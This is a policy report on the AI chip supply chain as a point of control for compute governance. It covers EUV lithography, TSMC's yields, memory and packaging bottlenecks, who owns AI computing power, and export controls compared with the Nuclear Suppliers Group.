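In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 low-NA EUV machines. It planned to increase this by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30 percent increase for 2028. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed supply in both years, and some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

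In the first half of 2026, ASML sold low-NA EUV machines for an average of €231 million and High NA machines for €396 million. Its backlog was €38.8 billion at the end of 2025. About €25.5 billion of that was for EUV, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. At the low-NA price, that is about 110 machines, or 20 months of work at the 2026 rate. Hsiao (2026) reported in the trade paper Digitimes, in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, that ASML can raise prices even against the wishes of TSMC, its largest customer.

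Sixty-five EUV machines are easier to track than centrifuges, of which Libya alone ordered 10,000. A government could keep a record of every EUV machine in the world, and a stolen one would soon need parts and service from its manufacturer.

The drawback of controlling machines is that a single one can produce so many chips. ASML's main model can expose 220 wafers an hour. If one averages a third of that over a year, and each wafer of AI processors needs 20 EUV exposures, it can handle about 32,000 wafers a year. If each wafer has room for 60 large processors and half of them work, that makes close to a million processors. These are round assumptions, and the machine would be useless without the rest of a fab, but the estimate shows why controls on machines have to be much stricter than controls on chips. Diverting a thousand chips adds only that many to a country's supply, while getting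 one EUV machine working removes the lithography limit for years. ASML says about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use.

### Other ways to print

Three other techniques come up as possible replacements for EUV.

Nanoimprint presses a pattern into the wafer with a stamp, so it doesn't need EUV light. Canon worked on it for many years and put a machine on sale in 2023. But the stamp touches every wafer, and its tiny features have to stay intact through thousands of pressings. Dylan calls this an unsolved problem and reports that analysts don't expect nanoimprint to replace EUV soon for the most advanced chips.

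Electron beams can draw finer lines than EUV can print, and mask makers already use them, but each beam draws the pattern one spot at a time. A 300 mm wafer contains about 7 × 10¹⁴ spots measuring 10 nm by 10 nm. At a billion spots a second, one beam would need eight days for a single layer, while an EUV machine takes about 16 seconds. Matching that speed would take some 43,000 beams, all steered accurately at once. The Dutch company Mapper tried to build a machine with more than 10,000 beams but went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents.

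Directed self-assembly uses polymers that arrange themselves into fine, regular stripes or dots. It is cheap and the features can be very small, but another process has to print the guide marks that position the polymers. The stripes also have too many flaws, and most circuits aren't regular stripes. The technique makes more sense as an aid to lithography than as a replacement.

Canon is the most plausible second supplier, but its success would do little for buyers excluded by export controls, because Japan, like the Netherlands, has restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment since 2023. It would matter far more if a country that does not cooperate on these controls built a working machine, whatever technique it used.

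### Why the work went to TSMC

Several companies own EUV machines, including Samsung, Intel and the big memory makers. Yet TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips and has around 60 percent of the contract chipmaking market, according to *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also found that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. TSMC's share of AI accelerators is harder to determine, but it makes the main ones designed by Nvidia, AMD and Google, so it must have close to the whole market outside China.

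If the machines were all that mattered, Samsung and Intel wouldn't be so far behind. A large part of the difference is yield, the fraction of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model:

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Take two fabs, one with 0.1 defects per square centimeter and the other with 0.3:

| Chip | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
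|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1 cm² | 90% | 74% |
| Large AI processor, 8 cm² | 45% | 9% |

The weaker fab can still make phone chips profitably, but it gets only five good AI processors from a wafer with room for 60, while its rival gets 27. Real yields are higher because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. Even so, a mediocre fab always loses a larger share of large chips than of small ones to defects, and AI chips are about as large as lithography machines can print.

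Fabs reduce defects mostly through practice. Engineers change one of the hundreds of steps, wait weeks or months for the wafers to come out, and look at what went wrong. A fab with more wafers running can try more changes at once and catch rarer faults. Its yield improves, customers bring it more orders, and it gets still more practice. TSMC has an extra advantage because it makes only chips that other companies design, so Nvidia and AMD can both give it their designs without strengthening a competitor.

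Cost also limits how many companies can make the most advanced chips. A leading-edge fab costs about $20 billion or more, and its equipment starts to fall behind within a few years, so the owner has to run it at full capacity from the start. GlobalFoundries, once a serious competitor, gave up on 7 nm chips in 2018. That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only companies outside China still competing to make the most advanced chips.

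By July 2026 Intel was using High NA machines in Oregon to print certain layers of some of its laptop processors in volume, with yields matching those from low-NA machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). That shows Intel can run the newest equipment, but not whether it can make very large AI chips for other companies at a competitive yield. Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla at a new plant in Texas, so at least one large customer is willing to rely on it.

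TSMC has been expanding in Arizona, where its first plant started volume production of 4 nm chips at the end of 2024 and produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025. At that point the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

A secret fab is therefore much harder to build than a secret centrifuge plant. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab for frontier AI chips is too big and complex for anyone to build covertly today, and they expect that to hold for some years. However, they add that a violator may be able to use less advanced chips as algorithms improve, and simpler fabs are easier to hide. Even then, the fab would probably be easier to spot than the data center it supplied.

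### The risk to Taiwan

The concentration of production makes advanced chips controllable, but it also puts most of the supply in Taiwan, in an earthquake zone about 100 miles from the Chinese coast. In a submission to the US government for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hunt and Zwetsloot warned that leading-edge production had become concentrated in places with a higher risk of natural disaster and conflict.

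Earthquakes have so far been the smaller worry. Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years struck in April 2024, and TSMC lost some half-finished wafers but had most of its equipment running again within days. A worse earthquake close to the main plants could do much more harm, particularly because ASML has no spare EUV machines to replace broken ones.

A war or blockade would be far more serious. Even undamaged fabs would stop without imported chemicals, spare parts and foreign engineers. The United States and its allies would then lose the chips they had been denying to China. ASML would also lose sales, since customers in Taiwan accounted for about 28 percent of its total in the first half of 2026.

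China would also lose many chips, because it buys heavily from Taiwan for phones and other products. But it would lose fewer advanced AI chips than the United States, because the controls already deny it most of them. Its own fabs could also keep running. A shutdown would therefore weaken the chip controls even if every rule stayed in force, because the controls work by keeping the American supply ahead of China's.

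The gap would take time to close because chips already in data centers would keep running. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that attributes only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner, so the Chinese share may be higher. American companies would start with a large lead, but their chips would age, and they would have few new ones to expand their stock or replace those that failed.

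The Combined Development Trust never had quite this problem. It depended on the Congo for ore, but ore can be stored, and the enrichment plants were in Tennessee. Chips lose their value within a few years, so a stockpile is a poor substitute for a working fab. Hunt and Zwetsloot wanted Congress to pay for advanced fabs in the United States, along with training and easier immigration for their workers. TSMC's Arizona plants are a step in that direction, and they don't loosen the chokepoint, because the same company runs them. They will offer real protection only once they can both make and package chips at a scale much closer to Taiwan's.

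## Memory, packaging and the owners of data centers

A processor from TSMC's fab can't do much without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies data at the speed it needs. Advanced packaging joins the two on one base. In 2025 and 2026, memory and packaging limited the output of AI chips more than lithography did.

### Why a fast processor waits for its memory

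A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the processor reads through the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training, and does about two arithmetic operations with each. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, which speeds things up.)

A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each can run on a single Nvidia H100. The chip can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory and do up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

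reading time = 70 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second ≈ 0.021 seconds

arithmetic time = 2 × 70 × 10⁹ operations ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 0.00007 seconds

The chip therefore can't generate more than about 48 tokens a second for one user, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Doubling the processor's speed would barely increase that rate. With ordinary server memory, which delivers roughly 0.5 trillion bytes a second, the limit would be about 7 tokens a second.

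Companies that run models get around this by serving many users at once, since one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. In this example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 300 users. But each conversation also takes up memory, and the model already fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. This is one reason newer chips have much more memory, such as Nvidia's B300, which has 288 gigabytes.

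Slow memory slows training less than it slows text generation, because training processes large batches of text in each pass. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still reduces the number of chips available for training.

### Building a stack

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. A single DRAM chip isn't especially fast. HBM gets its speed from having a great many connections:

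data rate = number of data lines × bits per second on each line ÷ 8

An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines, while a stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048. Each line in the stack carries 8 billion bits a second, so the stack transfers about 2 trillion bytes a second, roughly 40 times as much as a fast ordinary module.

To make a stack, the manufacturer etches tiny vertical holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper, so signals can pass straight through the silicon. It grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimeter, which exposes the ends of the copper. It then stacks the dies, often 12 of them, and bonds them with heat and microscopic solder bumps. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. SK Hynix has TSMC make the base dies for its HBM4, so even the memory depends partly on TSMC.

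Stacked memory is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99 percent chance of surviving the process, 89 percent of stacks work. At 96 percent, only 61 percent do. Manufacturers can repair some faults, but a newcomer with slightly worse bonding would throw away a lot of good memory.

### Three makers

Only SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make HBM at scale. HBM is made from DRAM, and the same three companies had 87 percent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Park 2026, *DRAM revenue up 24.5% in the third quarter*, in Korean). Taiwan's memory makers mostly sell older types. China's CXMT, which had 10 percent of the DRAM market in the second quarter, is also trying to make HBM.

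Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives these shares of HBM revenue:

| Company | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% |

The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to Kwon (2026) in *Samsung expected to pass SK Hynix in third-quarter HBM revenue* (in Korean). Bernstein worked this out from regional export statistics, so the order could be wrong. The estimate casts doubt on SK Hynix's claim to investors in July that rivals couldn't quickly reproduce its advantages in yield, quality and customers' trust, which Jie (2026) reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*.

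Kwon also reports that SK Hynix had trouble with the data signals in its HBM4, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. Each new generation of HBM gives the other two makers a chance to catch up. But this is weak evidence of how fast an outsider could catch up, because Samsung was already the world's largest DRAM maker.

Despite the shortage, HBM was cheaper in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while ordinary DRAM prices surged, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. Micron has said HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so manufacturers give up a lot of income to make HBM when ordinary memory is expensive. SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM while its HBM4 was late.

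Buyers will probably have to pay more to win that capacity back. The price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack could rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027, according to a Korea Economic Daily report relayed in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026).

SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year of the memory shortage and thinks the shortage will last until at least 2030 (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Both men run companies that sell memory, and talk of a long shortage encourages customers to sign contracts early.

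SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers and made an 80 percent operating margin in the third quarter, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (2026). Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines, including the EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory makers and TSMC are therefore competing for the same 65 or so machines that ASML can build this year.

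High-bandwidth memory has three makers in two allied countries, few enough for export controls to manage, and by early 2025 US rules had already closed most of the Chinese market to them. It is a looser chokepoint than EUV because three companies have mastered the process separately.

### Packaging, and the step that set the pace

TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon covered in wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects it to the rest of the computer. A processor with eight HBM4 stacks needs more than 16,000 data lines, and conventional packaging can't fit that many wires in such a small space.

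TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI uses outside estimates for the years to 2025, and the forecast for 2026 comes from the market research firm TrendForce, as relayed by techsoda, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 |

Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years and may nearly double in 2026. ASML, by comparison, plans to make 30 percent more EUV machines in 2027. Packaging is easier to expand because its features are much coarser than those made in a fab. Still, nearly all of the new capacity belongs to TSMC, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a similar scale or yield.

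From late 2024 to early 2025, packaging was the main limit on AI chip output. As TSMC expanded, HBM became the main limit and has remained so through 2026. Packaging has still been scarce. TrendForce expected TSMC's CoWoS supply to fall about 20 percent short of demand early in 2026 and about 10 percent short by the end of the year.

Epoch found that in 2025 the four big American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips. The rest of the logic went into phones, computers and other products. An AI chip designer that wanted more processors could outbid a phone maker for space in TSMC's fabs, but there were few other buyers to outbid for HBM. Logic may become scarcer as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3 nm process.

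Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52 to 63 percent of what these designers spent on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. The processors, which only TSMC makes in quantity, accounted for about 13 percent.

HBM has been the bottleneck because it limits how many chips everyone gets, but EUV is the stronger chokepoint because an excluded country would find it hardest to replace. Cutting off HBM can, within months, stop a country from finishing AI chips, even if it has a large stock of processors, whereas cutting off EUV machines mainly limits what its fabs can make years later.

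### Who owns the computing power

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but the figure is in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power. Epoch AI puts total sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The count traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

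Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the conversion:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations of an H100)

A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, while a million Nvidia H20s, which were designed to fit US export limits, count as about 150,000.

That can be misleading because the formula leaves out memory. The H20 reads 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, more than the H100. Running the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, it could generate 57 tokens a second for one user, compared with 48 for the H100. The H20 loses this advantage when serving more than about 40 users at once. So the figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents may understate China's capacity to run models, though it is a better guide to China's capacity to train them.

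The figures below show ownership at the end of 2025. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports the company figures, which come from Epoch. The figure for "other identified companies" is the remainder of the 15.7 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
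| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Other identified companies | about 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

The top five are the American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers. Their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

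Nobody has counted these chips one by one. Epoch infers the totals from company accounts, analysts' estimates and statements such as Nvidia's that its four or five largest customers bring in about half its data-center revenue. Without a register of serial numbers and locations, a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents could go missing unnoticed because the gap would fall within the estimates' margin of error.

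A control on Nvidia's sales alone would miss every AI chip from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These TPUs make up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. A control on HBM or CoWoS would cover Google's chips too.

### What a hyperscaler can refuse

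Data center ownership is less concentrated than uranium enrichment, where four companies had nearly all the world's capacity in 2022. A customer that one hyperscaler turns away can try another hyperscaler or a smaller cloud company such as CoreWeave, or buy its own chips if it can get them.

A cloud company is a useful point of control because it keeps the hardware. Nvidia has little control over a chip after selling it, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. In this respect a cloud company resembles Urenco, which enriches uranium for power companies without handing over its centrifuges. A cloud company also knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, which is often enough to spot a very large training run.

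The owner of a data center may not know much about what a customer is doing. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could end those services quickly, but it said the reporters' sources had information it couldn't get itself because of its privacy commitments to customers.

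This control also reaches some leading developers better than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. But Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division mostly use their parent companies' chips. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. A rule that requires cloud companies to check their customers does not affect this in-house use unless it also covers a company's own projects.

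The hyperscalers have reasons to be lenient even with outside customers. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A hyperscaler that refused to run a dangerous training job for a company it had invested in could lose both a large customer and part of its investment.

Data center owners can also fight the rules. Oracle publicly attacked a January 2025 US rule that would have limited how many advanced chips companies could place in much of the world. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the government dropped the rule, which many others had also criticized.

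Most designers of AI treaties seem reluctant to leave the checking to the companies that own data centers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, but only two require compute providers to verify their customers' identities. In the nuclear industry too, international inspectors check Urenco's plants, even though the British and Dutch governments together own two-thirds of the company.

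## Export coordination among supplier states

The United States can't close most of the chip industry's chokepoints by itself, because many of the key companies are in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It needs those governments to turn away the same buyers it does. Nuclear suppliers ran into this problem in 1974 and took almost twenty years to build a system that dealt with most of it.

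### The London meetings

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. According to Stewart (2025) in *Finally a functional regime*, no inspectors monitored the reactor because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear-armed members will work toward disarmament. The treaty left gaps in export control because its export rules covered equipment and materials but not know-how, and because France, a major exporter, had refused to sign.

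The suppliers were also competing for customers, so one that insisted on strict terms could lose orders to another. West Germany was arranging a large nuclear sale to Brazil on inspection terms that American officials thought too loose. France was preparing to build the Chashma reprocessing plant in Pakistan, a project it later abandoned.

Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose to start with a small, private meeting of the main suppliers. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how he persuaded France to attend; West Germany would not have come without France. France wanted all decisions made by consensus, its existing contracts left unaffected, and the talks kept confidential, and Kissinger agreed. French officials remarked that the result would be the least common denominator, and the chief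 American negotiator admitted that this was the nature of such things.

Seven governments met in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. By November they had a set of guidelines and a "trigger list" of nuclear materials, equipment and technology. Exporting anything on the list triggers a requirement for IAEA inspections in the buyer's country.

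The suppliers couldn't agree on how far inspections of buyers should reach. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, known as full-scope safeguards. France would require inspections only of what a supplier had sold and what the buyer made with it. British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers favored the stricter rule and that two more would accept it if France did. France didn't, and after September 1977 the full group stopped meeting for more than thirteen years. Stewart puts most of the blame on France but also finds that the Carter administration, which cared mainly about reprocessing and had set up a separate international study of it, lost interest in the group.

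The break in meetings made it harder for suppliers to coordinate. As early as 1976, Britain had signs that Pakistan was trying to buy centrifuge inverters. With no supplier meeting where they could raise this, British officials drew up their own list of countries to approach. They thought five made suitable inverters and six more might. They left out other countries that could have made them, including the Soviet Union, because they feared giving Moscow a chance to gain influence in Pakistan.

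### The second list, and an exception

After the 1991 Gulf War, Western governments learned how far Iraq's nuclear weapons program had advanced with imported industrial goods that weren't on the trigger list. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), as the London group had become known, added its dual-use list and made full-scope safeguards a condition for selling trigger-list items to states without nuclear weapons. France joined the treaty that year, which removed its old objection. The rule for dual-use goods is milder and requires inspections only at the facility that will use the import, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

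The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China. It has no secretariat and no general budget, and its guidelines have no legal force until each member writes them into its own law, according to the group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The group does not vote on individual sales. A government that refuses an export tells the others, and they are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. Since 2004, members have also agreed to have the power to block exports of unlisted goods when they suspect a link to a weapons program.

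The group's members refuse very little. By its own account, almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programs that inspectors can't fully see.

The largest exception is for India, whose earlier nuclear test led to the creation of the NSG. India never joined the treaty, and it tested more weapons in 1998. In 2005 the United States decided to pursue nuclear trade with India anyway, and in September 2008 the NSG agreed to allow sales to India's inspected civilian facilities. India had promised to separate these from its military facilities, continue its moratorium on testing and tighten its export controls. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for a while, but no member used its veto. The consensus rule lets any member block a decision, but it is hard for a small state to be the last one opposing the United States.

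### An unpublished deal

Export controls on chipmaking equipment developed differently from those on nuclear material. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American-made equipment for producing advanced chips before it had an agreement with the other main suppliers. American companies such as Lam Research lost Chinese sales that their foreign competitors could still make.

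The new US export rules were partly meant to persuade the Dutch, who had complained that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese fabs make up for their lack of EUV lithography. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, called the rules a "down payment" that showed his government had "skin in the game".

In January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal, which they have never published. Its contents have to be worked out from the rules that followed:

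| Date | Government | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Exporters need a license for the most precise DUV immersion machines, from ASML's NXT:2000i upward |
| July 2023 | Japan | Exporters need a license for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, unless the buyer is in a trusted country |
| October 2023 | United States | Two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, need an American license if they are for advanced chipmaking |
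| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same two models need a Dutch license instead |
| December 2024 | United States | A foreign direct product rule covers chipmaking equipment |

The Dutch and American rules sort machines by overlay, a measure of how accurately they line up one layer of a chip with the layer below. The first Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometers or less. The American rule extended the limit to 2.4 nanometers.

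Japan's list is broader than the Dutch one. It includes cleaning, deposition and etching equipment as well as lithography, because Japanese companies are strong in many steps of chipmaking.

The United States has two legal ways to control a machine built in the Netherlands, one of which depends on the machine's American parts. A foreign product bound for China normally falls under American export rules only if American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. In October 2023, the United States lowered this threshold to zero for the two older ASML models, so a single American component was enough to bring a machine under the rules.

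The US foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. The United States used a version of it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The December 2024 version covered shipments of ASML machines from third countries, while the Dutch and Japanese governments kept control of exports from their own territory.

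The Dutch government took back the licensing of Dutch machines from Washington when it extended its own rule in September 2024. ASML (2024) called this a technical change and didn't expect it to affect its finances.

### The rush to ship

The agreed rules took months to have much effect. In September 2023, the Dutch government issued licenses that let ASML keep shipping newly restricted machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and its share of the company's immersion machine sales rose from 26 to 45 percent, according to Dylan. American officials protested, and the Dutch government revoked licenses for two of the newest models in January 2024.

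Despite this, the older machines were still being sold. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion machine sales in 2024. *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), estimates that they bought about 90 of the 129 machines ASML shipped worldwide. China now has about 343 of ASML's immersion machines, according to Huxiu's *US wants to cut off DUV servicing in China* (2026, in Chinese). If both figures are right, China bought roughly a quarter of them in 2024, while the allies were still aligning their rules.

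Nuclear suppliers also made allowances for existing deals. France insisted in 1975 that its existing contracts be left alone, and the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards exempted older agreements. But a chipmaker with cash can stock up on lithography machines between the announcement of a control and its deadline, while a buyer can't do the same with reactors because they take years to build.

### Did ASML give the Dutch any leverage?

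The Netherlands is the only country that makes EUV machines, which might be expected to give it a strong bargaining position. Bradford, Li and Waxman write in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that ASML gives Europe "great leverage" in chip supply chains. Dylan tested this idea by interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials who had worked on the negotiations, then coding their answers. Dylan treated ASML as a best case, reasoning that if it doesn't let a medium-sized country influence the United States, few other companies will.

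The interviews supported the view that the Dutch wouldn't have restricted immersion lithography machines when they did without American pressure. No former US official cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for not using the foreign direct product rule, which one called a "pistol on the table". The main reason was that the Biden administration wanted to work with its allies rather than coerce them. Some officials also worried that foreign companies would respond to the rule by designing American parts out of their products.

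ASML depends on the United States almost as much as the United States depends on it. Its EUV light sources come from San Diego and some of its inspection tools from San Jose, and it builds EUV machines under a license from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to American customers, it would ruin the country's most valuable company, and the United States could retaliate through finance or defense.

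Dylan doesn't say how many people took part in the study, and former officials may not like to admit that a small ally made them nervous. They were also describing an administration that chose to be patient, so their answers don't show what the Dutch could have done against a more aggressive one.

Arguably, the Dutch got more than this suggests, because the United States restricted its own companies first and the Dutch rules came in slowly. Dylan isn't convinced by either point, because the United States would have imposed its October 2022 controls only if it expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking, and the two sides had agreed on the timetable in advance. But the extra licenses of September 2023 weren't what American officials thought they had agreed to. Although the Netherlands couldn't refuse the controls, it could delay them, and a few months was enough time to ship dozens of machines.

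### Keeping old machines running

The argument has since moved to servicing the machines that China already owns. They need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. By April 2024 the United States was pressing the Dutch to stop this work (Fortune, 2024). That September the Dutch government began requiring a license for spare parts and software updates for the machines it had restricted, according to Digital Watch's *Netherlands aligns with US on ASML export restrictions*. The requirement stopped short of a ban, and ASML has continued to service machines in China.

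Fedasiuk and Torres want to go much further. They object that current rules depend too heavily on who the buyer is and what it says it will make. For example, a fab can order a machine for 28 nm chips and then use repeated exposures to make 7 nm ones. They propose rules based on what a machine can do, a presumption against any license for China, and an end to servicing for machines above the same technical threshold.

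The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would put much of this into law. It would ban exports to China of all immersion DUV machines and several other kinds of equipment, and it defines servicing to include remote software updates, training and advice. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

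*US Congress pushes MATCH Act to widen chip equipment ban* (Yeh, 2026, in Chinese) reports that in early December, supporters were trying to attach the act to the annual defense bill before Congress left for the holidays. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026). His government has been working with Germany, France and the European Union to keep the act out of the defense bill. If that fails, it plans to lobby the US administration not to enforce the act.

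China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the restrictions would reduce the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that other technicians could take over the servicing, so a ban would push China to develop its own maintenance industry and the West would permanently lose its influence.

He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable. A ban on servicing would hurt most at the start, when Chinese fabs would have few spare parts and little experience with the harder repairs. Its effect would probably fade after that, because immersion machines have been in commercial use for about two decades and Chinese engineers know them far better than they know EUV. Washington has to decide whether to use up this leverage now or keep it for a crisis.

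### Two regimes compared

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Chip equipment controls |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 48 governments | Mainly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan |
| Legal basis | Published guidelines, which each member puts into national law | An unpublished deal, national law and American rules that reach abroad |
| Shared purpose | Stop more states from getting nuclear weapons | Limit China's ability to make advanced chips |
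| Offer to buyers | Civilian nuclear trade in return for inspections | None for China |
| Enforcement | Persuasion and shared notice of refusals | The threat of American controls |

The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because, like the United States, it did not want more nuclear-armed neighbors. Kissinger remarked that any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States. The allies that control chip exports have less in common. The United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI and military technology, while Dutch policy put more weight on reducing dependence on Chinese imports than on restricting exports to China. Dutch officials have also complained that Washington wants ASML to give up sales to China while it lets American companies sell powerful AI chips there.

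Countries can qualify for nuclear trade by accepting inspections, and most that want civilian nuclear power have done so. Access to this trade gives them a reason to tolerate the system, although many developing countries have long complained that it is a cartel. China cannot get an EUV machine by accepting inspections or making promises, so its best option is to build its own.

Chip controls have stronger enforcement than nuclear controls. When Russia agreed in 1994 to supply India with a nuclear power plant and enriched uranium, other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could complain but had no penalty to impose. The United States can prosecute a foreign company that breaks its chip export rules, or cut it off from American suppliers. The chip regime can therefore act faster, but it depends heavily on one government's policy. If the United States relaxed its rules, the Dutch and Japanese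 would have little reason to keep theirs.

### Rare earths

Pakistan, Iraq and Libya had little to threaten their suppliers with, but China can threaten to withhold rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It mines about 70 percent of the world's supply and refines around 90 percent. Some of these metals go into the strong magnets used in cars, weapons and the motors that move wafers inside ASML's machines.

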